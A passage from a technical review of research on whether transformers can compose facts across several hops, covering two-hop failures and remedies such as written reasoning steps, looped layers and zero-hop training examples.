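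The models reliably found stated facts. When the prompt gave five people's birth years and the question asked for one of them, all the models scored above 99%. The transformers still scored at least 99.5% with 500 tokens of unrelated text in between. But the models often failed to follow the link from one person to another. If the best models followed the link in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of 50% means they followed it about a quarter of the time.

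Gemini 3 Pro can link two facts from memory, yet a model can fail to link two sentences in its prompt. This may seem odd, because models usually draw conclusions more easily from premises in the prompt than from memorized facts. But familiar facts have an advantage over random names and years, because training text may already connect the subject of a question with its answer.

The larger difference is between the models. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which are trained only to predict text. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 were also trained to follow instructions and reason. The two results would conflict only if the models were similar.

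Allen-Zhu argues that his models lacked practice at combining facts. In one of his earlier studies, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became nearly perfect at retrieving facts over several hops when its training data included examples of the task. That transformer had small added layers that mix information between neighbouring words, but the 8-billion-parameter models with the same layers did not reliably solve the birth-year task. A much smaller model can therefore do better if its training includes examples of the task. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining because he expects the skill to be harder to teach later.

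Ordinary training to follow instructions may not provide that practice. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions about invented families, places and numbers, with all the facts in the prompt. The model answered every sub-question correctly in 36 of 165 cases, and in most of those it still got the main question wrong. They report this failure rate as 88.9%, but their results for the separate tasks add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78%.

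To find out whether short-chain training helped, a trainer should measure the gap in the same model before and after training, with the facts in the same place and the same rule about writing out steps. Comparing a newly trained 8-billion-parameter model with Gemini 3 Pro's 60% would mix the effect of the training with the models' other differences.

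## Combining facts learned in separate training examples

When researchers invent the facts, they can also choose which ones to combine in training examples and which to present only separately. Models trained this way often recall two facts perfectly but still fail to combine them. Whether they succeed depends mainly on how the second fact was used in training.

### Invented spouses and birth cities

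In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 invented triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's birth city. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps. These examples gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 triplets, the training data contained only the single facts. With 30 wordings of each question, the full training set had 68,580 examples. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about the 243 triplets.

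All four models learned the single facts. They did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

The models weren't close to the right answer. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the test loss, which falls as a model gives the correct city a higher probability, even if it still names another one. The loss was about the same for the correct cities as for the same cities shuffled randomly among the questions.

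The 2024 version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its subtitle presented the failure as general. The current version has a more neutral title and describes language models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. The finding that models fail to combine two invented facts still holds, but they did better when one of the facts was real.

### One invented fact and one real one

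In this experiment, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model who created her favourite language. To answer, the model had to recall from its earlier training that Martin Odersky created Scala.

The experiments used 17 datasets of about 20 invented facts each, and 63 kinds of question. On average, the model got over 99% of the invented first facts and about 65% of the real second facts right. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps. Assuming it succeeded only where it knew both facts, it answered about 30% of the questions for which it knew both, a compositionality gap of about 70%. So the model can combine facts from separate training examples, but it usually doesn't.

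Accuracy also rose above zero when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of composition because, as Balesni and colleagues suggest, a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to associate Russ directly with Showing. Someone training on implications should therefore keep the two links of a test question in separate training documents, or the test may measure association instead of composition.

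### Why the second fact needs a second copy

A transformer passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, using each layer once. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it must identify John Lennon early enough for later layers to look up his wife. If the fact about his wife is only in layers before the one that identifies Lennon, the model can't retrieve it.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, traced this process in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. They used 40,000 single facts, of which 95% also appeared in combined examples and 5% appeared only on their own. Kohli and colleagues later used the same design.

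With 7.2 combined examples for each individual fact, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the new two-hop questions built from the 95%. Its accuracy on them eventually approached 100%, but only after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalization is called grokking. On questions built from the 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

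A higher ratio of combined examples to single facts made the model generalize sooner. At 18 combined examples per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on the new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not make it generalize sooner, and no ratio helped with the 5%.

Wang and colleagues then examined the trained model's layers. Each two-hop question consists of three symbols: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. The model answers it as follows:

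1. The layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and hold the bridge entity at the position of the first relation.
2. The same layers carry the second relation forward at its own position.
3. The layers above layer 5 combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the answer.

The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second hop. Training rewards storing that copy only if the fact is the second hop in some combined example. On questions about the 5%, the lower layers still found the bridge entity, but the upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

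The ratio matters because storing extra copies of the single facts has to take less space than memorising the combined facts. Memorising this whole dataset means storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combined ones. Composing requires at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 in all. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores less.

By the same count, two-hop reasoning would have saved no storage on the data of Balesni and colleagues. Each of their 450 combined facts used a different second fact, so copying those second facts into later layers would take as much storage as memorising the 450 answers. This calculation is an inference, but Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have given the models too little pressure to learn two-hop reasoning.

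*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the idea of two copies with a different method, measuring how much information models of different sizes can store. It finds that a transformer must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not to answer them with written steps. After writing down the bridge entity, the model starts again from the first layer, so it can look up both facts in the same layers.

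### Comparisons avoid the problem

A model can compare two people's ages by looking up both at once, in the same layers, rather than one after the other. When Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on such comparisons, it could also compare facts that it had seen only on their own.

A harder version of the task tested transitivity. For some entities, the training data left out attribute values, such as ages, and gave only comparisons with other entities. To compare two such entities, the model had to connect them through others whose values it knew. It scored 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, scored at most 37.3% when given the facts in the prompt.

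However, Wang and colleagues found that the model had worked out most of the missing values during training and compared those, so it did not need to follow a chain for each question. A good score on ages or sizes therefore does not show that a model can join implications.

### Four kinds of two-hop question

In Wang and colleagues' test, both hops used facts from the 5%, so the results did not show what happens when only one fact is missing from the combined examples. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four test sets, named II, IO, OI and OO. The first letter describes the fact in the first hop, and the second letter describes the fact in the second. "I" means the fact was available for building combined training examples, and "O" means it appeared only singly.

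| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Used in combined examples | Used in combined examples | Perfect after long training |
| OI | Seen only singly | Used in combined examples | Improves later in training |
| IO | Used in combined examples | Seen only singly | Near chance |
| OO | Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance |

Whether generalization succeeds depends on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues call generalization on OI reliable in their summary but a partial improvement when they present the training curves, so it may be less complete than on II.

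A random sample of new questions would mostly hide this failure. The 40,000 facts can form about 800,000 two-hop questions, of which 273,600 are in the training data. Of the remaining 526,400, only about 40,000 have a second fact that appeared in training only on its own. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score about 92%.

To explain why the first fact does not need combined examples, Zhang and colleagues swapped internal representations of the bridge entity. For example, if two facts led to the same person, they took the model's representation of that person from one fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reached the person through the other. Early in training, the model usually missed the answer after the swap. Later it usually answered correctly, first with representations taken from facts in the 95%, then with those from the 5%. These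 two improvements coincided with the gains on II and OI. The model had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, so the second lookup could start from any of these representations.

This pattern may also explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their questions about two invented facts correspond to OO, since neither fact appeared in a combined example. The question about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen resembles OI, because the fact about her is new but the fact about Scala's creator may well have appeared as a second hop in web text. This comparison is an inference, because nobody outside Meta can check which combinations were in Llama 3's training data.

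### The right layers are not enough

If the only problem were where the second fact is stored, storing it in later layers should fix it. Balesni and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They taught the model the first facts by updating only layers 0 to 12, then the second facts by updating only layers 12 to 24. They then updated all the layers on the two-hop examples, and ran the whole sequence twice.

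The model still failed on the new two-hop questions, and its loss stayed close to chance. Balesni and colleagues also point out that if facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would already be in the right order. So if order were the only obstacle, the original models should have scored around 50%.

They suggest the form of the bridge entity may be another obstacle. When a model learns that Hay was born in Showing, the word "Hay" appears in the text. When it answers the question about Russ's spouse, it has only the representation of Hay produced by the first lookup. A representation that works well for producing the word "Hay" may work poorly for looking up where Hay was born.

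Zhang and colleagues found evidence for a similar mismatch in their small transformer. When the model recalled a single fact, its lower layers found the answer, and a nearly linear transformation described what the upper layers did with it. Training on single facts had therefore taught the upper layers to pass on answers rather than look them up from a bridge entity.

They then added the missing training for the layers from layer 5 upwards. They used the facts that the model had seen only on their own, and supplied the entity and relation as internal representations instead of words. This substantially improved accuracy on IO and OO, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions. The second fact apparently has to be in later layers and in a form that a lookup can start from. A looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can meet both conditions without storing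 a second copy of the fact.

Balesni and colleagues also tried to help Llama with the first hop by adding a loss that rewarded it for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether finding the bridge entity in new questions would have been enough to improve its accuracy.

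### What combined examples buy

Karmim and colleagues tested how far combined examples help in ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and attributes such as a birthday, a birth city and a university. Everyone appeared in biographies that gave single facts. Half of the people, the exposed group, also appeared in text that combined facts, while the other half were held out from it. Each person's friend and enemy came from the same half as that person, so no held-out person appeared in a combined example.

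The researchers trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on this text. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and the held-out half. A model trained without any combined text answered 97% of one-hop questions correctly and about 1% of two-hop questions.

They then compared nine ways of adding text about the exposed people. An implicit sentence leaves out the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." An explicit sentence names it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." Some formats used structured records with labelled fields instead of sentences, and one of these added only single facts. The table shows the baseline and four of the formats.

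| Added text about exposed people | Exposed, one hop | Exposed, two hops | Held-out, one hop | Held-out, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Explicit sentences | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Implicit sentences | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Implicit records | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and records | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

None of the nine formats helped with two-hop questions about held-out people. In some rows, the model had also forgotten many single facts about these people, probably because the added text left less room for their biographies. But forgetting can't explain the failure in general. In a repeat with a Llama-style model of the same size, training on implicit records left one-hop accuracy for held-out people at 99%, but two-hop accuracy was still 1%.

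Explicit sentences alone did not help, even for exposed people. The model can predict "Ashford" from Delia Crane's name in these sentences, so it never has to produce the city from Marcus Halloway's name alone. For transitivity augmentation, this suggests writing the derived example as "A implies C", without B, if the model will have to answer directly.

The gains for exposed people may not come from composition either. Karmim and colleagues held their test questions out of fine-tuning, but they drew the added text from the whole exposed group. The model may therefore have read the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend and only had to recall it. In the six formats with implicit text, the model answered 54% to 76% of the exposed group's two-hop questions correctly. When they counted only questions where it also got both single hops right, the figures were lower, at 44% to 60%. A model that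 joins facts should do better when it knows both, so the drop suggests recall, though the two sets of figures may come from different runs. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of composing.

Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% in every condition, even for exposed people. Training on the added text, which contained combinations of two facts but none of three, therefore did not help with three-hop questions.

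More extensive fine-tuning made things worse. When the researchers updated all of the baseline model's weights on one- and two-hop questions, it answered 99% of two-hop questions about the exposed group correctly. But its one-hop accuracy for held-out people fell to 1%, meaning it could recall almost none of the facts about them. Trainers should therefore retest recall of single facts after training on combinations.

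### Longer combinations need more examples

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data small GPT-2 models need to answer questions with two, three and four hops. A typical question is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The training set includes every individual fact and a random sample of the questions, and the test uses other questions with the same number of hops. Because the sample is random, nearly every fact also appears in training questions at the position where the test needs it. This makes the test similar to II, the easiest of the four sets.

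Yao and colleagues started with enough two-hop questions for nearly perfect accuracy, then increased the number for longer questions until the model scored at least 80%. The table also shows this number as a share of all possible questions, calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Dataset | Hops | Training questions | Multiple of two-hop amount | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
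| 10 relations | 2 | 4,000 | 1 | 80% |
| 10 relations | 3 | 20,000 | 5 | 40% |
| 10 relations | 4 | 80,000 | 20 | 16% |
| 20 relations | 2 | 20,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 relations | 3 | 200,000 | 10 | 25% |
| 20 relations | 4 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grows quickly, though the share of possible questions falls. These multiples are rough because the researchers tried only a few amounts of training data. With 20 relations, the four-hop model scored 6.3% after training on a million questions and 100% after two million, so the threshold lies between those amounts. They also did not look for the smallest number of two-hop questions that would work. If fewer would have been enough, the true multiples are larger.

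Most of this growth comes from the number of ways to combine relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

Training on shorter questions first, an approach called curriculum learning, also greatly reduced the data needed. The model trained on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three lengths. It then needed only 5 times as much data to learn four-hop questions as to learn two-hop ones, instead of 100 times as much. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly. Short chains can therefore prepare a model to learn longer ones, but this experiment does not show depth extrapolation, because the model still trained on 100,000 four-hop questions.

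The four-hop model did its lookups one after another. Replacing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, replacing the second had the most in layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered in later layers. If each hop needs its own layers, a model of fixed depth can follow only a limited number of hops.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers needed for k hops, but it is far too weak to explain this pattern. The bound is k/(8pdH), where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.18 million, so the bound does not rule out a single layer handling a million hops. The evidence that depth limits the number of hops comes from the observed lookups.

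### What this predicts for transitivity augmentation

None of these studies trained a model on derived implications and tested it on new ones, so the predictions below are inferences. They apply to implications that the model learned in training and must recall without writing out its steps.

In a simple chain, adding two-hop conclusions to the training data should not teach the model to derive new ones. In the World Cup chain, for example, the link from reaching the semi-finals to reaching the quarter-finals is the second link in only one two-hop conclusion, that reaching the final implies reaching the quarter-finals. If the trainer holds that conclusion out for testing, no two-hop training example uses the link in second place. The test question is then of the IO or OO kind, on which the small transformers failed.

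Branches could solve this problem. A team that plays in the third-place match must have reached the semi-finals, as must a team that reaches the final. A trainer can add the conclusion that playing in the third-place match implies reaching the quarter-finals, then test whether the model concludes the same about reaching the final. Both conclusions use the link from the semi-finals to the quarter-finals, so this test is of the II or OI kind, where the transformers did better. One such example is unlikely to be enough. Wang and colleagues' results suggest using each link in many combined examples, so that composing links takes less storage than memorising conclusions.

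Three-hop conclusions should be harder still, because the third link would have to be available in even later layers. However, the three-hop failure that Karmim and colleagues found may overstate the difficulty for implications. Their model could not use a friend's birth city as the next bridge entity, because a city is neither a friend nor an enemy. But a model that learns the derived conclusion that reaching the final implies reaching the quarter-finals has learned another implication. It could use this as a first link and add the step from the quarter-finals to the round of 16, covering three hops with two lookups. The upper layers would still need to have learned that last step as a second link.

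The amount of data needed may also grow more slowly as chains get longer than it did in Yao and colleagues' experiment, because "implies" is a single relation and so there is only one combination of relations at any chain length. But a claim can directly imply several others, and each branch adds more possible paths. If a claim has three direct consequences and each of those has three more, there are nine two-hop paths from the original claim.

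A trainer can check these predictions by recording whether each implication appeared as a first link, as a second link or only on its own, and then building the four test sets of Zhang and colleagues. If the model is accurate on II and OI but fails on IO and OO, the augmentation helps only with links it used as second links. Asking the same questions but letting the model write out its steps shows whether it still knows the links, since the fine-tuned models of Balesni and colleagues could join them that way.

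## Giving the model more steps of computation

A transformer that answers immediately does the same amount of computation for two hops as for twenty. The computation can grow with the chain if the model writes down each intermediate item and reads it back, or if it applies the same layers repeatedly before it answers. Both methods turn a long chain into many repetitions of one short step, and both have helped models follow chains longer than any in their training, though how much longer varies widely.

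### What a fixed number of layers costs

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" when the facts are in the weights. They describe two ways to build a transformer with k layers that answers k-hop questions directly:

- Each layer holds a lookup table of all the facts and completes one hop. With 1,000 people and ten relations, the table has 10,000 entries, and a five-hop question needs five copies of it.
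- The model's representation of each person already contains the answers to all k-hop questions about that person, and the layers only select the right one. With ten relations, there are 100,000 different five-hop questions about each person and a million six-hop ones.

They also prove that a model with small representations must store a lot in its other weights, so it is hard to keep both small. This bound concerns the model's size and does not prove that every k-hop question needs k layers. If the model can write out the intermediate answers, a single layer is enough for any number of hops.

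A related limit applies when the links are in the prompt. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with any fixed number of layers cannot reliably name the last item of a long enough chain in one step. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. It also covers models that may write a fixed number of steps, so the number of written steps has to grow with the chain.

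The theorem does not give the chain length at which the model fails. The models in earlier sections failed on chains far shorter than the 2,048 links estimated earlier for 12 layers, so their failures were probably due more to what they learned than to this limit.

### Following a chain in writing

A model that can write out its steps can use a simple algorithm, called chain traversal:

1. Read the last item written, or the starting item if there is none yet.
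2. Find a link that begins with that item.
3. Write the item that the link leads to.
4. Stop on reaching the item in the question or the end of the chain. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

To decide whether winning the World Cup implies surviving the group stage, the model would write "reached the final", then "reached the semi-finals", and so on. The self-ask prompts described earlier work similarly, but with follow-up questions instead of links.

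A model can learn this algorithm from short chains because finding the next item is the same task at hop 3 and at hop 30. But a longer chain usually means a longer prompt with more irrelevant links, and each extra hop is another chance to make a mistake. If a claim has several direct consequences, the model also has to choose which link to follow, and may have to go back and try another.

### Learning to traverse from the final answer alone

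Ran-Milo and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow a chain when the reward depends only on the final answer. Each prompt contains the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting item. The model writes items until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that chain is the one it started on.

A model can earn the reward inefficiently, for example by wandering back and forth along the right chain for a long time before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to efficient traversal if enough of the training questions start within a small, fixed number of steps of the end. The model then takes the right step with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even from starting points farther away than any in training. If every training question starts at least a fixed fraction of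 the chain's length from the end, the model hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with chain length.

Short questions matter because an untrained model often jumps to an unrelated item, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it jumps on 20% of its steps, it has a 41% chance of completing a four-step question without a jump, so the reward often depends on whether it followed the links. On a 40-step question, that chance is about 1 in 7,500, so the reward is almost always random.

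The proof covers a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. It assumes the model already slightly prefers stepping forward to stepping backward, and that training changes only some of its weights. The researchers dropped most of these simplifications in an experiment with chains of 12 items. They trained the model only on questions that took at most four steps, then tested it on questions that took up to 11. The model answered every test question correctly by chain traversal.

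This is a clear case of depth extrapolation, but the test was easy in other respects. In both training and testing, every prompt contained two 12-item chains, so the model faced more steps but not longer prompts. The model also did not have to learn when to stop, because the program ended its answer at the end of either chain.

The researchers also trained two ordinary language models, each with about 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained shuffled equations for 15 variables, each with the value 0 or 1, and a question about the value of one of them. A question's depth is the length of the longest path of equations from a given value to the variable in the question. All the test questions had a depth of 14.

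| Depths in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models learned almost nothing useful from the hardest questions alone, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training on depths up to 9 was enough for high accuracy at depth 14. More variety in the training data does not explain the benefit of easy questions. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on depths 4, 9 and 14 but 52.9% after training on 12, 13 and 14, although both training sets had three depths.

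However, training only on very simple questions did not prepare the models for the hardest ones. This result supports training on a range of depths rather than only on one- and two-hop chains, though Ran-Milo and colleagues do not settle what minimum mix of depths is needed.

The model that Yu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning extrapolated much less well. It could write only four sentences, which may have been too few to work through eight facts. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

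### Learning from written steps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study training on data that include the correct intermediate steps. Each problem gives a starting value and a series of instructions for changing it, and the model writes the value after each instruction. They prove different results for two kinds of instruction.

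In the easier kind, exactly one instruction leads from any value to any other, just as exactly one turn moves a dial from one position to another. After training on problems of one and two steps, the model can solve those of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the size of its vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The theorem does not give a value for c. With a vocabulary of 10,000, dᶜ would be 100 if c were 0.5, but only about 2.5 if c were 0.1. The theorem also applies only as the vocabulary becomes very large, so it can't predict how far a particular model will extrapolate.

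In the harder kind, the instructions are arbitrary shuffles of the positions, and the theorem guarantees only that the model can handle problems twice as long as those it trained on. The model can then write solutions to these longer problems and train on them, which prepares it for problems twice as long again. Ten doublings would take it from two steps to 2,048.

Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention, which a transformer uses to select the relevant parts of its prompt. The model has to find the instruction for the current step, and each irrelevant instruction in a longer prompt draws some attention away from it. With shuffles, many different instructions move a given position to the same place, so the model can read the wrong instruction and still give the right answer. Training then does less to correct the mistake.

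This explanation may be incomplete. In the experiments, the dial had six positions and the shuffles rearranged five, so a randomly chosen wrong instruction would give the right next value one time in six on the dial and one time in five with the shuffles. Those odds are similar, but the results were very different. After training on five-step problems, the model was nearly perfect at up to 160 steps on the dial but succeeded only on much shorter problems with the shuffles. Three rounds of self-training, on 10, 20 and 40 steps, raised its performance with the shuffles to the level of the dial.

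This test was more demanding than the one on 12-item chains because the prompt grew with the number of steps, the model had to continue from its own earlier answers, and an error at any step counted as a failure. The theorem uses a more lenient measure of accuracy, in which the model is given the correct earlier steps each time. But the first mistake in a written chain always follows correct steps, so the chance of any mistake is at most the number of steps times the average error per step. If the average error is small enough, the guarantee extends to the whole chain.

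The proof also makes strong simplifying assumptions. The transformer has one layer and no position encoding, and most of its attention weights are held at zero during training. The model first learns to apply an instruction, then to find the right one.

Training on written steps should have an advantage when the items in an implication chain have distinct names, because a model that reads the wrong link would usually write the wrong item. A model that learns only from a yes-or-no answer can read the wrong link and still be right half the time.

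### How errors add up in a long written chain

Writing out the steps helps because each step is easier to get right. But if a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it still completes a chain of k steps correctly with probability only pᵏ, so a long chain requires extremely high accuracy on each step.

| Steps | Whole chain right at 99% per step | At 99.9% per step | Error rate needed for 95% of chains right |
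|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 1 in 98 |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 1 in 390 |
| 160 | 20% | 85% | 1 in 3,120 |

A test on short chains may not detect such small error rates. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 five-step chains, or 5,000 steps. Its true error rate could still be about 0.06% per step, which would make it fail on about 9% of 160-step chains. To rule this out, a trainer needs to test the model on many more short chains or directly on long ones.

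These figures rest on the assumption that a single mistake ruins the answer, but Ran-Milo and colleagues show why some mistakes do not. A model that steps backward along the right chain can still reach the end by following the links forward as usual, without having to detect the mistake. Suppose it steps forward 90% of the time and backward 10% of the time. Its chance of taking 100 steps without a backward one is only about 1 in 38,000, but it will still reach an end 100 links away in at most 125 steps on average. A jump to the other chain is more serious, since following the links from there leads to the wrong end.

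A model could also check its work and correct mistakes. At 99% accuracy per step, correcting 90% of the errors would reduce the error rate to 0.1% and raise success over 160 steps from 20% to 85%. But if the model also changed one correct step in 200 to a wrong one, success would fall to about 38%. A trainer should measure both how often checking fixes wrong steps and how often it spoils correct ones. Self-correction is also not automatic. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

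### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer passes its input through a block of layers, feeds the result back into the same block, and answers after a chosen number of loops, without writing out intermediate steps. A four-layer block with eight loops does as much computation as 32 ordinary layers but has the weights of only four. Every loop can use every fact stored in the block, so the fact needed for the second hop doesn't have to be stored in a later layer than the fact needed for the first.

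Kohli and colleagues tested held-out composition on the two-hop dataset described at the start, where 5% of the facts never appear in combined examples. Four-layer and eight-layer transformers without loops failed completely on questions that combined those facts. With two loops, the four-layer model answered at least some of them correctly, and with four loops it learned the task much faster. It fitted the training data after about 100 passes through it, but needed thousands more to succeed on the held-out questions.

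The depth extrapolation experiment used a smaller dataset with 200 entities and ten relations. Training began with single facts and two-hop questions and added the next length each time the model reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. The table shows the longest chains that two of the models could follow. Training stopped at 12 hops for both models in the last column.

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain in testing | Longest chain in testing, after training up to 12 hops |
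|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |

The models could extrapolate to longer chains only if they had trained with more than four loops and used even more in testing. When the training chains had at most 12 hops, choosing the number of loops at random between two and eight during training worked as well as always using eight. Varying the number of loops also let the model learn longer chains in training. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not extrapolate at all.

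These models extended their range by at most about 60%, whereas the written chains of Huang and colleagues grew from 5 steps to 160. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the benefit of extra loops is limited. Beyond about 15 loops, the randomly looped model did not improve on longer chains. As loops are added, the right answer's lead over the closest alternative rises and then declines, an effect called overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline can make the answer wrong. Kohli and colleagues reduced wasted computation by stopping when the answer was stable and confident, but this did not remove the limit.

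Models that had learned only two-hop questions could not answer longer ones, and they extrapolated only after training had covered longer chains. One model took over 1.3 million training steps to learn questions of up to four hops, but very few more steps to learn questions of up to 19. This suggests that it had found a reusable procedure.

Models did much better on an earlier version of the dataset. Those trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80, but they were using a shortcut. The answer often depended only on the last few relations in the question. If two people were born in the same city, for example, every later hop gives the same answer for both, such as the city's country and that country's capital. After enough hops, the starting person may hardly matter. Kohli and colleagues found the shortcut by swapping the model's internal representations at different points in a 60-hop question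 and checking which swaps affected the answer. They then changed the dataset so that no relation sends two entities to the same one, which keeps the paths apart.

The limits in the table are also approximate. With six loops, ending training at 12 hops instead of 13 reduced the longest test chain from 17 hops to 14. With a standard random initialization, five runs of the same model gave very different results, and some did not extrapolate.

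### Helping the second lookup without more steps

As described earlier, the first lookup may leave the bridge entity in a form the second can't use, and looping alone doesn't fix this. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that this mismatch kept ordinary looped transformers from fully solving its held-out two-hop questions. Inserting the bridge entity's standard embedding, the vector the model uses when it reads that entity as input, nearly eliminated the shortfall without further training.

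The paper's own model, also called DiscoLoop, passes both its internal state and the embedding of its current best guess to the next loop. This is similar to writing "John Lennon" and reading it back, except that the name never appears in the output. The model did well on artificial two-hop tasks, and the change also helped in ordinary pretraining. The paper leaves for future work whether the model can follow chains longer than those in training.

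Changes to the training data can address the same mismatch without loops. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds "zero-hop" examples, in which the model sees an entity and must output the same entity. These examples encourage the model to represent the entity the same way whether it is the answer to the first hop or the start of the second. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, such examples are necessary for two-hop reasoning.

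Extra steps of computation are not always necessary. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* solved the held-out problem in an eight-layer GPT-2-style model by giving it each single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder. The placeholder moves the fact's relation to where the second relation appears in a two-hop question. The model eventually answered all the two-hop questions about the held-out facts correctly.

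The method failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, probably because nothing then connected that format to the two-hop examples. It also failed when the training data contained no two-hop examples. The same study found no composition on its more complex dataset when it used zero-hop examples without two-hop ones. Zero-hop examples succeeded on simpler data, but according to the study, this may be because the model directly associated the starting entity with the answer.

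Applied to implications, the placeholder method would mean training on every link in the second-hop position, including links that appear in no derived example. Nobody has tested this on implications. The method also addresses only held-out two-hop compositions and does not give the model more computation for longer chains.

### Choosing between the remedies

The table compares what each method extended.

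| Method | Training | What it extended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, reward for the answer | Questions needing few steps, or a range of depths | From 4 steps to 11, and from depth 9 to 14, with no longer prompts | Proof for one layer, and tests on a one-layer model and two 3-billion-parameter models (Ran-Milo and colleagues) |
| Written steps, correct steps in the data | Five-step problems | Up to 160 steps, with longer prompts | Proof and tests for one-layer models (Huang and colleagues) |
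| Looped layers | Single facts and chains of up to 12 hops | Up to 19 hops, and separately two-hop questions about held-out facts | Small models on artificial data (Kohli and colleagues) |
| Loops that also pass on an embedding | Single facts and two-hop questions | Two-hop questions about held-out facts | Mainly artificial tasks (*DiscoLoop*) |
| Facts in the second-hop position | Single facts in two formats and two-hop questions | Two-hop questions about held-out facts | Small models on artificial data (*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*) |

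Written steps are more practical for most trainers because they work with existing language models and there is stronger evidence that they help with long chains. Looped layers would be useful where the model must answer immediately, but the successful models above were trained from scratch, with a single symbol for each entity and relation. Real text adds varied wording, irrelevant details and names that span several tokens.

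Kohli and colleagues note that larger looped language models, such as Huginn and Ouro, often beat ordinary models with more parameters on benchmarks. These results alone do not show that the looped models follow chains internally. One analysis of Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, found little evidence of latent reasoning, while another found that its internal states differed between right and wrong answers.
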